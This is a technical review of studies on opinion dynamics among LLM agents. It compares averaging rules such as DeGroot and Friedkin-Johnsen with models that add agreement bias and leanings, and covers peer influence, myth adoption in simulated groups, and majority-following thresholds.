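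Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, used negated statements to separate a model's view on a topic from its habit of agreeing. They asked agents to rate their agreement, from −2 to 2, with statements such as "Vaccinations are necessary for public health" and with the same statements negated. A consistent view would give opposite scores. If a model's agents settle at 1.2 on a statement and at −0.4 on its negation, half the difference between the two scores, 0.8, measures the view, and half their sum, 0.4, measures the habit of agreeing.

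In the experiments, two agents running on the same model exchanged arguments for five rounds on each of twelve topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. The researchers assigned each agent one of five starting opinions by giving it a monologue defending that opinion, and they ran every combination 25 times. They then fitted a statistical model in which four forces move an agent:

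- interaction, towards the other agent's opinion
- topic bias, towards the model's own position on the topic
- agreement bias, towards full agreement with whatever the statement says
- anchoring bias, which draws the second speaker towards the first speaker's opening opinion (and is unrelated to hidden anchors)

Each force is proportional to the agent's distance from its target and can fade over time.

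In all six models, topic bias explained more of the movement than any other single force. On questions with a scientific consensus, the agents moved strongly towards it, while on matters of taste the opinion they moved towards was closer to neutral. These target opinions roughly matched the ones the models gave when asked without any assigned view, so a researcher could estimate the targets before a conversation starts.

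Agreement bias varied much more between models. It was about as strong as topic bias for Llama 3.1 8B, moderate for the two versions of Mixtral, close to zero for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and negative for Qwen 2.5, whose agents tended to disagree with statements. Anchoring bias had almost no predictive value, and in five of the six models it pushed the second speaker away from the opening opinion.

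Interaction tended to be stronger than topic bias for GPT-4o mini and Grok, the more capable models. Their agents also changed their opinions least, so this result is partly due to a small bias. The distance between two Grok agents hardly shrank. In most models, all the forces faded within a few rounds, so a constant leaning weight is only an approximation, and agents may stop before they reach the position they lean towards.

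Erica Cau's group in Pisa found an even clearer case of agents agreeing without holding a consistent opinion. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), agents running on Mistral and Llama models debated the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle of whether a ship whose parts have all been replaced is still the same ship. The agents started in opposed camps, and the groups ended up agreeing with the statement under debate, whether it said that the ship was the same or that it was different.

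*Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) found that agents did not accept every opinion they heard, and were more likely to accept one that was more favourable to the statement than their own. An agent that disagrees is easily persuaded by one that agrees, but rarely the other way round. This asymmetry moves the group's average towards agreeing with the statement, even though each change of opinion is a response to another agent. Because the leaning comes from how agents respond to one another, a rule that adds a separate pull to fixed weights describes the result better than it describes the mechanism.

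A later study, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), placed a hundred agents in networks with more or fewer links between camps. Each agent had a score from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) for the claim that the ship is the same. In each debate, an agent could accept, reject or ignore another's argument, and the software then moved that agent's score one step towards the other's, one step away or not at all, respectively.

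With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, groups divided equally between the two extremes moved to mild or moderate agreement within about twenty rounds if the camps were well connected. Other groups started with 90 agents strongly against the statement and only 10 strongly in favour. Among these, "agree" (a score of 5) became the most common opinion in the network where links join only agents from opposite camps.

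Averaging predicts part of that shift. If every link joins the two camps, each camp has half of all the link ends, so the ten agents in favour together have half the influence when everyone weights their neighbours equally. Averaging would then move the group's mean from 0.6 to a neutral 3, and only the shift beyond 3 has to be explained by a preference for agreement. When more of the links were inside the camps, most agents in these unbalanced groups stayed on the negative side.

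With Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, both camps kept almost all their members for a hundred rounds in every network. Agents began to change their opinions only when the prompt also included the distribution of opinions among their neighbours.

### Where averaging seems to be enough

He and colleagues judge the classical rules more favourably. They ran twenty-round conversations about the character of a man called Noah among five agents, one at each of five stances from strongly positive to strongly negative. They conclude that the agents' opinions are "largely consistent" with the Friedkin-Johnsen rule for four of the five models they tried, all except Mistral Large. For DeepSeek V3, DeGroot's rule was enough, with a typical error of about 0.01 per prediction, compared with 0.11 for Mistral Large.

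This result may not conflict with the other studies. The researchers invented Noah so that the models would have no prior opinion of him. If the models' leaning is absent or neutral, only averaging is left to shape their opinions. Brockers and colleagues' results also suggest that leanings matter less where training has given the model no firm position.

But the experiment couldn't have detected a neutral leaning. The five assigned stances are symmetrical, so their average is roughly neutral. When everyone reads everyone, averaging therefore moves each agent towards almost the same point as a neutral leaning would. An experiment can distinguish the two explanations only if the group starts lopsided, as it did in Yazici and colleagues' tests on Bitcoin and veganism.

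He and his colleagues also didn't fit a rule with a leaning, or test their rules on new conversations. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule for five agents has 25 free parameters, and one conversation provides 95 opinion changes for estimating them. Many of those changes are tiny once the agents agree. Pokharel and Dantu's results for gpt-oss show that a good fit of this kind can mean little.

A more recent paper, *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), tests six models from three companies. Ten agents, with short personas and starting opinions spaced evenly from −0.8 to 0.8, discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for twenty rounds, each reading all the others' responses. The researchers fitted several rules to each conversation, penalising extra parameters. They also had the same agents answer the same questions for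 twenty rounds without discussion. The table compares the standard deviation of opinions at the end with its starting value of 0.47.

| Model | Best-fitting rule | Final standard deviation with discussion | Final standard deviation without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Pull towards the two extremes | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Pull towards a shared leaning | 0.21 | 0.35 |
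| Claude Opus 5 | Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undecided | 0.08 | 0.16 |

In the middle column of names, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule fits best for three models and a shared leaning for only one, which seems to support He and colleagues. But the last column shows that opinions in five of the six models moved closer together even when no agent read another, which weakens that support. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case, because its agents converged just as much alone as in discussion. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule models that convergence as mutual influence, and it fits well only because the personas were symmetrical, so a pull towards the middle looks like a pull towards the group.

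For GPT-4.1, however, discussion clearly had an effect, since its agents' opinions moved apart without it. The comparison is imperfect because the agents in the silent version also wrote no statements, and writing an argument might itself change an agent's next answer.

The best-fitting rule for a model can also change with the topic. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues changed the topic to a four-day working week, the best fit became the Friedkin-Johnsen rule for Claude Sonnet 5 and the pull towards the extremes for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The six models still ranked in a similar order on both topics by how much disagreement remained.

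### How far prompts and scoring produce the leaning

Probine and colleagues warn that their leaning term may reflect the prompts and the scoring method as well as the model's views. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues show how much a prompt can matter. When they gave Claude Opus 5 agents firmly committed personas, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity, all the agents stayed on their assigned side for twenty rounds without discussion, but only 60% did with discussion. Agents with milder personas had converged without influence from their peers. So for the same model and topic, whether a researcher finds a strong leaning or strong social influence depends on a few words in the persona.

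The form of the debate also matters. Cau and colleagues' agents, whose opinions did not move, and Probine and colleagues' agents, whose opinions drifted, both ran on Gemma 3 4B, but the topics and tasks differed. In the ship debates, an agent's score could change only if the agent explicitly accepted or rejected an argument, while in the simulated social network a slight change of tone between posts was enough.

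Scoring errors matter less when they are consistent. If a scoring method places every opinion 0.1 too high, or compresses the scale by half, averaging still describes the scores exactly, because the averaging weights sum to one. Such errors can't create a leaning, though they can put an existing one at the wrong point on the scale.

Inconsistent scoring can make agents appear to be pulled towards a leaning. Probine and colleagues score an agent's starting opinion from the instruction that assigns it, and all later opinions from the agent's posts. If their method scores the same opinion differently in the two kinds of text, the whole group will appear to jump at its first posts, and the fitted rule will attribute that jump to such a pull. This might help explain why the fitted weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts restated each agent's assigned position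 before every post and called it stable.

Random errors also inflate the leaning weight. Suppose agents never change their minds, but the method that scores them makes errors that account for 30% of the variance in the scores. An unusually high score is partly luck, so that agent's next score will on average be 30% closer to the group's mean. Fitting a rule with only self-weight and a leaning would then give h = 0.3, about what Probine and colleagues found, even though no agent changed its mind. But random errors can't shift the mean of a large group, so they don't explain the improvement of up to 88% in predicting it. The direction of a fitted leaning is therefore more trustworthy than its weight.

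Brockers and colleagues provide the best evidence that leanings exist outside the prompts and the scores. When they reworded the question used to measure opinions, their estimates for Llama hardly changed. They also altered the leaning itself by training five versions of Mixtral, each on 725 Telegram messages expressing one level of agreement that climate change is an important issue. After training, agents moved towards positions that rose with the level of agreement in the messages. Ordinary Mixtral agents leaned towards agreement even when assigned strong disagreement, while the version trained on strongly disagreeing messages leaned towards disagreement.

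## Do language models give one another fixed weights?

Adding a leaning to the averaging rule changes where agents end up, but the rule still assumes that an agent gives a peer the same weight in every exchange. Researchers can check this by measuring single exchanges. An agent's realised weight on a peer is how far it moved towards the peer, divided by the distance between them beforehand:

realised weight = (new opinion − old opinion) / (peer's opinion − old opinion)

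Suppose an agent at 0.30 hears a peer at 0.70. If the agent moves to 0.50, halfway to the peer, the realised weight is 0.5. If it moves past the peer to 0.78, the weight is 1.2. If it moves away from the peer to 0.25, the weight is −0.125. Averaging allows only weights from 0 to 1, because any other weight puts the agent outside the range between the two opinions. If weights were fixed, the weight would also be the same for every topic, every wording and every pair of opinions.

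### What eight small models did

Dhayalkar measured realised weights in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The 45 test claims were 15 true statements, 15 popular myths (such as that goldfish have a three-second memory) and 15 statements with no settled answer. Each test was a short scripted chat. The earlier turns showed the model giving a probability that the claim was true, and the last turn reported another participant's estimate and asked the model to update its own.

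Seven positions for the agent, seven for the peer, four wordings and 45 claims make 8,820 tests per model. In another 315 tests per model, the last turn had no peer message and only asked the model to reconsider. The total across eight models is 73,080 measurements.

| Model | Left the opinion range | Left it against the model's solo movement | Moved away from the peer | Drift on true claims | Drift on myths |
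|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

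Drift here is the average change in a pair's mean opinion when each agent hears the other. If the agents averaged their opinions with equal weights, drift would be zero in every column.

The first column of percentages overstates how often a peer drove an agent out of the range. In one in seven tests, the agent and the peer held the same opinion, so the range was a single point and almost any movement left it. Models also change their opinions without a peer, so the next column counts only updates that left the range in the opposite direction to that change. For seven of the eight models, that share is 13% or less.

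### A negative weight is not always repulsion

Dhayalkar interprets the negative weights as active repulsion and correctly notes that no matrix of non-negative weights can reproduce it. But an agent's own leaning can produce negative weights without any repulsion. Suppose an agent at 0.30 always moves a quarter of the way towards its peer, while its own leaning lowers its opinion by 0.15.

| Peer's opinion | Agent's new opinion | Realised weight |
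|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |

The agent responds to the peer in the same way each time, but the realised weight ranges from −0.5 to 1. Subtracting the agent's solo movement before dividing would fix this, and Dhayalkar's tests without a peer would provide the measurements of that movement.

In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) avoids the problem by varying only the peer's opinion and fitting a line to the agent's responses. The slope of that line, which Yang calls the coupling gain, would be 0.25 for the agent in the table, whatever its leaning. Yang measured slopes of 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen 3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. Rewording the prompt made no difference. Even when Yang gave agents strong opinions and a hostile neighbour, none of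 the five models moved away from the neighbour. These models are far more capable than Dhayalkar's, so the difference could come from the models as well as the method.

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, do report backfire in about 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task. Their agents answer a two-option question, such as whether a text is sarcastic, then read a disagreeing peer's answer and explanation and answer again. An exchange backfires if the agent is then less likely to give the peer's answer than it was alone. This can happen only if the agent sometimes gave that answer alone, because otherwise the probability was already zero.

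The listener also sees one of its own earlier answers in the second round, and this reminder alone might make it stick to that answer. Removing the reminder for Qwen 2.5 72B listening to Llama 3.3 70B changed the backfire score from −0.58 to −0.03. So language models may rarely push one another away, even if their realised weights are often negative.

### How groups come to believe myths

Dhayalkar ran 640 networks of twelve agents for eight rounds each, with every agent hearing one neighbour per round. Depending on the model, the gap between the highest and lowest opinion grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, which can't happen if agents simply average their own opinion with their neighbour's.

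For larger groups, Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a lookup table and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for thirty rounds. Dhayalkar also checked the tables against the twelve-agent groups, where averaging produced errors 1.3 to 4 times as large as the tables did when predicting a single step.

Groups of agents running Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B or 7B, or Gemma 3 4B, came to believe false claims. Qwen 7B groups did so in 83% of runs and Gemma 3 4B groups in 88%. Most of those runs included some agents whose opinion Dhayalkar had fixed at 0.95, which could have pushed the others toward belief, but groups of twelve agents without any fixed opinions still ended at 0.73 and 0.79. Groups of Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral agents ended at 0.14, 0.35 and 0.47. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen 3B rejected claims that Qwen 7B accepted.

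The result covers only two myths, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains. It probably holds more widely for the two smallest models, because they drifted upwards about as much on myths as on true statements across all the claims. They tended to agree and showed no sign of weighing evidence.

Wording also changed the groups' final means. Peers gave the same number in a neutral, confident, unsure, or long but neutral message. With everything else identical, the gap between the highest and lowest final mean across the four wordings averaged 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model, and reached 0.85 in one case. Simulated groups of Qwen 3B ended at 0.30 on average when every message sounded confident and at 0.61 when every message sounded unsure. In some cases the effect of wording was too small to detect in a single exchange but became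 large over thirty rounds.

### Is the push constant?

Dhayalkar explains the false beliefs with a proposition that small pushes add up, as small errors do under averaging. A positive push of any size, if it is the same in every round, raises the group's mean until it reaches 1. If the claim is false, the group therefore ends up confidently believing it, wherever the group started.

The reasoning is valid, but the assumption of a constant push doesn't match the simulations well. Under a constant push, groups that start at 0.3 and 0.7 stay 0.4 apart until the higher one reaches the top of the scale. Dhayalkar fitted a line relating the groups' final means to their starting means. A slope of 1 means that the groups end as far apart as they started, and a slope of 0 means that they all end in the same place.

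The slope was about zero for the two smallest Qwen models, as the proposition predicts for groups that have reached the top. It was between 0.17 and 0.49 for Qwen 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 2 and Mistral, so groups of those models still partly tracked their starting points. A constant push gives such values only if some groups have reached the end of the scale and others haven't.

A leaning produces these slopes more naturally. If agents move a fraction h of the remaining distance toward the leaning each round, the slope after thirty rounds is (1 − h)³⁰, and values of h between about 0.02 and 0.06 cover the whole range. These values are close to the weak pull that would explain why Yazici and colleagues' agents converged at the predicted speed but on the wrong opinion.

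The direction of the push is a bigger problem for the proposition. On myths, the average push was slightly negative for Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 4B, so a constant push would have made their groups more sceptical, but the groups moved towards belief. The averages cover fifteen myths, four wordings and every combination of positions, while a real group discusses one myth from positions that are often close together. The push must therefore depend on the claim, the wording or the group's current opinion. If it depends on the current opinion, a group can stop well short of certainty, and a sceptical start might protect it after all.

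Yang ran a similar test on the newer models, with groups that started at different average opinions. On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, the final average closely followed the starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended near zero wherever they started, while groups of Gemini agents stayed at their starting average. So a model can have a strong leaning on one question and average the group's opinions on another.

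### Speed and destination

Dhayalkar also concludes that the shape of the network hardly matters. Across 27 simulated networks, connectivity by itself explained none of the variation in the final mean. In the groups of twelve, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

This is weaker evidence against the classical theory than it seems, because averaging makes much the same prediction. If 10,000 agents start with opinions unrelated to their place in the network, almost any weighted average of those opinions is close to the plain mean, unless a few agents have very large influence shares. The agents then settle near the starting mean, and connectivity determines how fast they get there. Averaging fails on a different point, since the starting conditions, including the share of stubborn agents, explained at most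 23% of the variation in the final mean. Dhayalkar's agents also hear from one neighbour per round in every network, so a denser network doesn't bring them more messages.

In experiments that measure speed, the network has a clear effect. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 to 100,000 agents playing the naming game, in which two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and they score a point if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. As in Dhayalkar's large simulations, the agents follow tables of a model's measured responses. The models here are Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

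When each QwQ agent had only four fixed partners, consensus took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as when any two agents could interact, depending on the word pair. With sixteen partners, it took at most 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents also reached consensus faster in denser networks, but Llama agents showed no consistent pattern.

The winning word rarely depended on the network. Of 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached consensus in every run, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs in every network. The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. In one, its agents settled on "tall" over "short" in at least 99.5% of runs when any two could meet, but on "short" in at least 94.5% of runs when each had four partners. The reversal grew clearer in larger groups, so it isn't a chance effect of small groups.

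Yang had groups of six agents argue in prose for four rounds. A denser network sped up agreement only if the agents readily changed their opinions. When each agent read two others, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents still had an opinion spread of about 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. The spread was about 8 when each agent read four others and below 5 when each read five. Groups of DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents stayed widely split in all three networks.

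When some agents never change their minds, their positions in the network can determine which opinion the group ends up with. Passaro and colleagues started with groups that agreed on one of two words, then added agents that always used the other. In their most uneven network, a typical group switched words when these agents made up 3% of the group and held the best-connected positions. It took 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the least-connected ones.

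In Dhayalkar's simulations, making 10% of agents immovable shifted the mean by at most 0.15, though it often prevented consensus. With Llama, the share of runs reaching consensus fell from 100% to zero. The two results may be compatible, since 10% is below the typical threshold for random positions and Dhayalkar's agents were estimating whether a claim was true rather than just trying to match one another.

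### The listener matters more than the speaker

If weights aren't fixed, we need to know what they depend on. Laustsen and colleagues compared seven open models from four companies, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on sentiment, sarcasm and common-sense questions. Their influence score measures how much a peer's answer raises the listener's chance of giving the same answer, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the listener always switches). Most scores were above 0.5.

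The scores varied more between listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than between speakers (0.10). Gemma 3 27B was the easiest to persuade on all three tasks, with average scores from 0.78 to 0.89, but it was also good at persuading others. On sarcasm, gpt-oss-20b was the hardest to persuade, at 0.28. Larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones of the same family. Small Gemma and Llama models persuaded their larger relatives at least as well as the larger models persuaded them, though small Qwen models did not.

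Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer in all ten repeats for 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet it switched answers more readily than any other model. Among the larger models, those that answered more consistently alone tended to be easier to persuade. A consistent answer may just be a model's default, with little reason behind it.

The same model can be more or less open to influence depending on what its prompt includes. On sarcasm, Llama 3.3 70B's influence on Qwen 2.5 72B scored only 0.13. The score rose to 0.76 when the prompt left out Qwen's own earlier answer, and to 0.53 when it included both models' answers but no explanations. Qwen's influence on Llama scored 0.53, and neither change affected it much. A developer who shortens the agents' messages to save tokens could therefore make one model much easier to sway while barely affecting another.

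The content of an explanation and its apparent author both affect how much weight a model gives it. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the explanations of Llama and gpt-oss, so that each model saw the other's reasoning presented as its own. Both models gave more weight to gpt-oss's reasoning, whether it was presented as their own or as the other model's. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) kept the text the same and changed only the label. Presenting a peer's response as the listener's own had an effect large enough to raise the probability of choosing its answer over one alternative from 50% to 68% for Qwen and 79% for Gemma. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had about a fortieth of that effect.

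By contrast, Yang found that models respond about as strongly to a number from another agent as to an impersonal number. So the important distinction may be between a model's own text and everything else. A peer's identity may also matter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a study in which models agreed more often with peers that shared their persona.

### One peer is a poor guide to a group

In a fixed-weight model, an agent that moves towards one neighbour must move at least as far towards five neighbours who share that neighbour's opinion. Yang's agents did this when the neighbours gave only numbers. The slope rose from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5.

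The pattern changed when neighbours wrote arguments. DeepSeek had a slope of 0.27 with one such neighbour, but only about 0.01 with a group. Claude and GPT-5.5, the two models that moved least towards a single number, moved most towards a group that argued in prose. As a result, one-to-one measurements ranked the groups in reverse order of agreement. DeepSeek had the highest one-to-one slope, but its groups stayed divided, while groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents came close to consensus.

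Across sixteen models, the more strongly a group pulled on a single agent in testing, the less divided agents tended to remain (correlation −0.70). A short test of one agent can therefore help forecast what a group will do. There is weaker evidence that models swayed more by one other agent are swayed less by a group. That correlation was −0.48 over fifteen models, which could be chance.

### Influence follows confidence, question by question

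Weights also change from one question to the next. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had five agents running on the same model discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, with each agent reading all the others. Each agent gave a probability for every option. The researchers then fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to each question separately and calculated how much each agent's starting opinion contributed to the group's final one. An agent that dominated one question often had little influence on another.

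The best predictor of an agent's influence was its confidence, which is 1 if the agent puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly across the options. Confidence relative to the other agents mattered more than confidence alone. A statistical model using confidence, agreement with the group and a few other measures identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Influence also differed by role, for example between agents given the role of a doctor and those given the role of a careless student.

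Some of this apparent influence may come from the model's own leaning. All five agents run on the same model, and the fitted rule has no term for that leaning. If the model favours option B and all the agents drift towards B, the rule will attribute the drift to the influence of whichever agent started closest to B. That agent would probably also look confident. The rule also has as many free parameters here as in He and colleagues' study, so some of the variation between questions is likely to be noise.

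Bause and colleagues use this picture to work out when a group beats its best member. They measure error by the squared distance between an agent's probabilities and the correct answer. The group does better if

specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret

Specialisation gain is how much the group would reduce its error by always following the agent that is best on the current question instead of the agent that is best overall. Diversity is the benefit of averaging opinions that differ. Routing regret is the extra error from giving weight to agents that aren't the best on the current question.

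Suppose there are two kinds of two-option question, equally common. Agent A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on the first kind and 0.5 on the second, and agent B does the reverse. Each agent's error is 0.02 on the kind it is better at and 0.50 on the other, which averages 0.26, so the specialisation gain is 0.24.

If the group gives 70% of the weight to the better agent each time, diversity is 0.067 and regret is 0.144. The group's error is then 0.097, much lower than either agent's. If it gives 70% to the worse agent, regret rises to 0.336 and the group's error to 0.289, so either agent would do better alone.

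The condition holds by definition whenever the group's answer is a weighted average, so the uncertainty is whether more confident agents are also more competent. In these experiments they were to some extent, but the gains in accuracy were small. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents without special roles answered 82.6% correctly after discussion. Averaging the agents' starting opinions gave 80.4%, and the best fixed weights gave 82.0%. On the other two question sets, discussion often did no better than fixed weights.

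These findings on confidence are separate from those of Laustsen and colleagues, who compared different models. When all agents run on the same model, one that is surer than its peers tends to win them over. That doesn't mean a confident model will resist a different model.

### Moving from yes to no, and from no to yes

The weight an agent gives its peers can also depend on which answer they favor. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered "Yes" or "No" to a question and that a certain percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite, then asked for its final answer.

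The agents' response to peer disagreement was S-shaped. They hardly changed their answers when few peers disagreed, then switched rapidly around a threshold. Gemini's threshold was usually above 60% of peers disagreeing, while GPT-4o mini often switched at 40% to 50%.

In *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks*, Hilbert concludes from more than a million simulated scenarios that AI stubbornness "completely inverts" with the direction of persuasion. Asked whether it valued green energy, Gemini usually gave up a "Yes" only when 85% of its peers disagreed, but gave up a "No" when 63% did. For questions about attitudes to green energy, it took 63% to change a "Yes" and 93% to change a "No". These figures are averages over three versions of each question.

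The wording of the questions could explain part of this more simply. The table shows the percentage of peers who had to disagree before the agent switched more than half the time.

| Question | From "Yes" to "No" | From "No" to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feeling because it is morally right | 65% | 95% |
| Positive feeling because of financial benefits | 55% | 95% |
| Positive feeling about benefits for the nation | 67% | 72% |
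| Intends support because it is morally right | 78% | 93% |
| Intends support for its financial benefits | 70% | 85% |
| Intends to support national policies | 82% | 75% |

The "No" answers are especially hard to change in the four questions that include a reason. Someone who likes green energy for other reasons would correctly answer "No" to those questions, so a "No" doesn't necessarily express a negative attitude. In questions without a reason, the difference between "No" and "Yes" almost disappears for feelings and reverses for intentions. For values, "Yes" is harder to change, which a leaning towards green energy or a habit of agreeing would produce.

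Thresholds like these can make the outcome depend on the network again. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put 100 agents in ten different networks and asked them the question about feelings and financial benefits. When 80% started at "No", every group in every network agreed on "No" within about five rounds. When 80% started at "Yes", groups in which everyone read everyone never reached consensus in ten runs, while groups in a lattice, where agents read only those near them, always did.

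The thresholds of 55% and 95% may explain this. If 80% of agents start at "No", the "Yes" agents see about 80% disagreement, well above the 55% at which they switch. If 80% start at "Yes", the "No" agents also see about 80% disagreement, but they need 95%, so in a fully connected group no agent switches. In a lattice, each agent reads only 19 others, so by chance some "No" agents have almost no neighbors that agree with them. Those agents switch first, which leaves the remaining "No" agents with fewer neighbors that agree.

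## When does following the majority override an agent's own leaning?

The green-energy questions allowed only "Yes" or "No", so an agent couldn't move partway towards its peers, as it would under averaging. Its peers could only change how likely it was to switch. Physicists have long used a model of this kind for magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the rest. The same model describes many language-model agents surprisingly well.

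Let m be the majority's margin, which is the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B. It is 0 in an evenly split group, 0.2 when the split is 60 to 40, and 1 when everyone chooses A. An agent that sees the margin m picks A with probability

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(bm + h))

The function tanh is S-shaped, passing through 0 and levelling off at −1 and 1. The number b is the pull of the majority, and h is the agent's own leaning, positive for A and negative for B. (In the averaging rule with a leaning, the same letters stood for a position and a weight.) An agent with a slight leaning towards B (h = −0.05) picks A 47.5% of the time when the group is evenly split.

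In a large group where everyone sees everyone, the margin stops changing when

m = tanh(bm + h)

Physicists call this a mean-field equation, because each agent responds to the average of the whole group instead of to particular neighbours.

If the agents have no leaning, the outcome depends on whether b is above 1. Suppose 60% of a group chooses A. An agent that copied one random member would pick A 60% of the time, which on average keeps the margin the same. With b = 1.5, the agent picks A 65% of the time. The increase compounds with each update until about 93% of the group chooses whichever option happened to be ahead. With b below 1, agents respond too weakly to sustain a majority, and the margin shrinks to 0.

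### Stuck on the option nobody prefers

With b = 1.5 and h = −0.05, the equation has three solutions, at m = −0.88, 0.10 and 0.83. At m = −0.88, 94% of the agents choose B, as expected when all of them lean towards B. But the group can also stay at m = 0.83, with 92% choosing A, because the majority adds 1.25 to the sum inside tanh and the leaning subtracts only 0.05.

The middle solution is a tipping point. A group with less than 55% on A moves towards B, and one with more moves towards A. Under averaging, even a weak constant leaning eventually determines where the group ends up, but when agents follow the majority, a weak leaning may never have that effect.

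A strong enough leaning removes the trap. As h becomes more negative, the upper resting point and the tipping point move towards each other until they meet and disappear. At that moment the curve tanh(bm + h) just touches the line m, so its slope, b(1 − m²), equals 1. Solving for m and putting the result back into the equation gives the largest leaning that the majority can override:

|h| = b√(1 − 1/b) − arctanh √(1 − 1/b)

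For b = 1.5, the limit is about 0.21. The table shows how quickly the limit grows as the majority's pull gets stronger. The last column shows what the limit means for the behaviour of agents that lean towards B.

| Pull of the majority, b | Largest leaning it can override | How often such an agent picks A in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 47% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 26% |
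| 3 | 1.30 | 7% |

So with b = 3, a majority for A can persist even when the agents would pick B more than 90% of the time in an evenly split group.

### Why larger groups stay stuck for longer

The equation describes an infinitely large group. In a real, finite group, chance shifts the margin, and eventually a run of unlikely choices takes the group past the tipping point. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but not forever.

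With 100 agents, about 92 choose A in the upper state, and the number has to fall to 55 before the group escapes. Until then, each change is more likely to add an agent to the majority than to remove one. A group of 100 therefore needs a net loss of about 37 agents, and a group of 200 needs a net loss of about 73 against the same odds. Because the probabilities of these unlikely steps multiply, the expected wait grows exponentially with group size. For b = 1.5 and h = −0.05, it is hundreds of rounds with 50 agents, tens of thousands with 100 and tens of millions with 200, if each agent updates about once per round.

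Size has a different effect on a group that starts from scratch. If each agent makes its first choice alone and picks A 47.5% of the time, the chance that more than 55% pick A is about 18% with 20 agents, 5% with 100 and one in a million with 1,000. Because chance matters less in larger groups, a large group almost always settles on the option its members prefer if nobody interferes, and almost always stays on the other option if something has pushed it there.

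### A thousand agents and two meaningless letters

In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia isolated the majority's influence by giving agents a choice in which they had no reason to prefer one option over another. They tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, all released in 2023 or 2024. An earlier version of the paper appeared as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024).

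Half of the agents in a group started with option "k" and half with "z". At each step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the others, under random names, with the option each supported. The prompt called the others "friends" and asked the agent which opinion it wanted to support, without mentioning agreement. The agent saw neither its own current option nor anything from earlier steps. The software also kept swapping the two letters at random, so that a preference for one letter couldn't favour one side.

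In groups of fifty, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in all twenty runs, within about ten updates per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never became unanimous. The S-shaped formula with h = 0 fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against the majority when the margin was small.

For most models the pull weakened as the list grew longer, while unanimity requires a stronger pull in a larger group. When everyone else supports one option, an agent picks the other with a probability of about e^(−2b). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2b) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if

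b > ½ ln N

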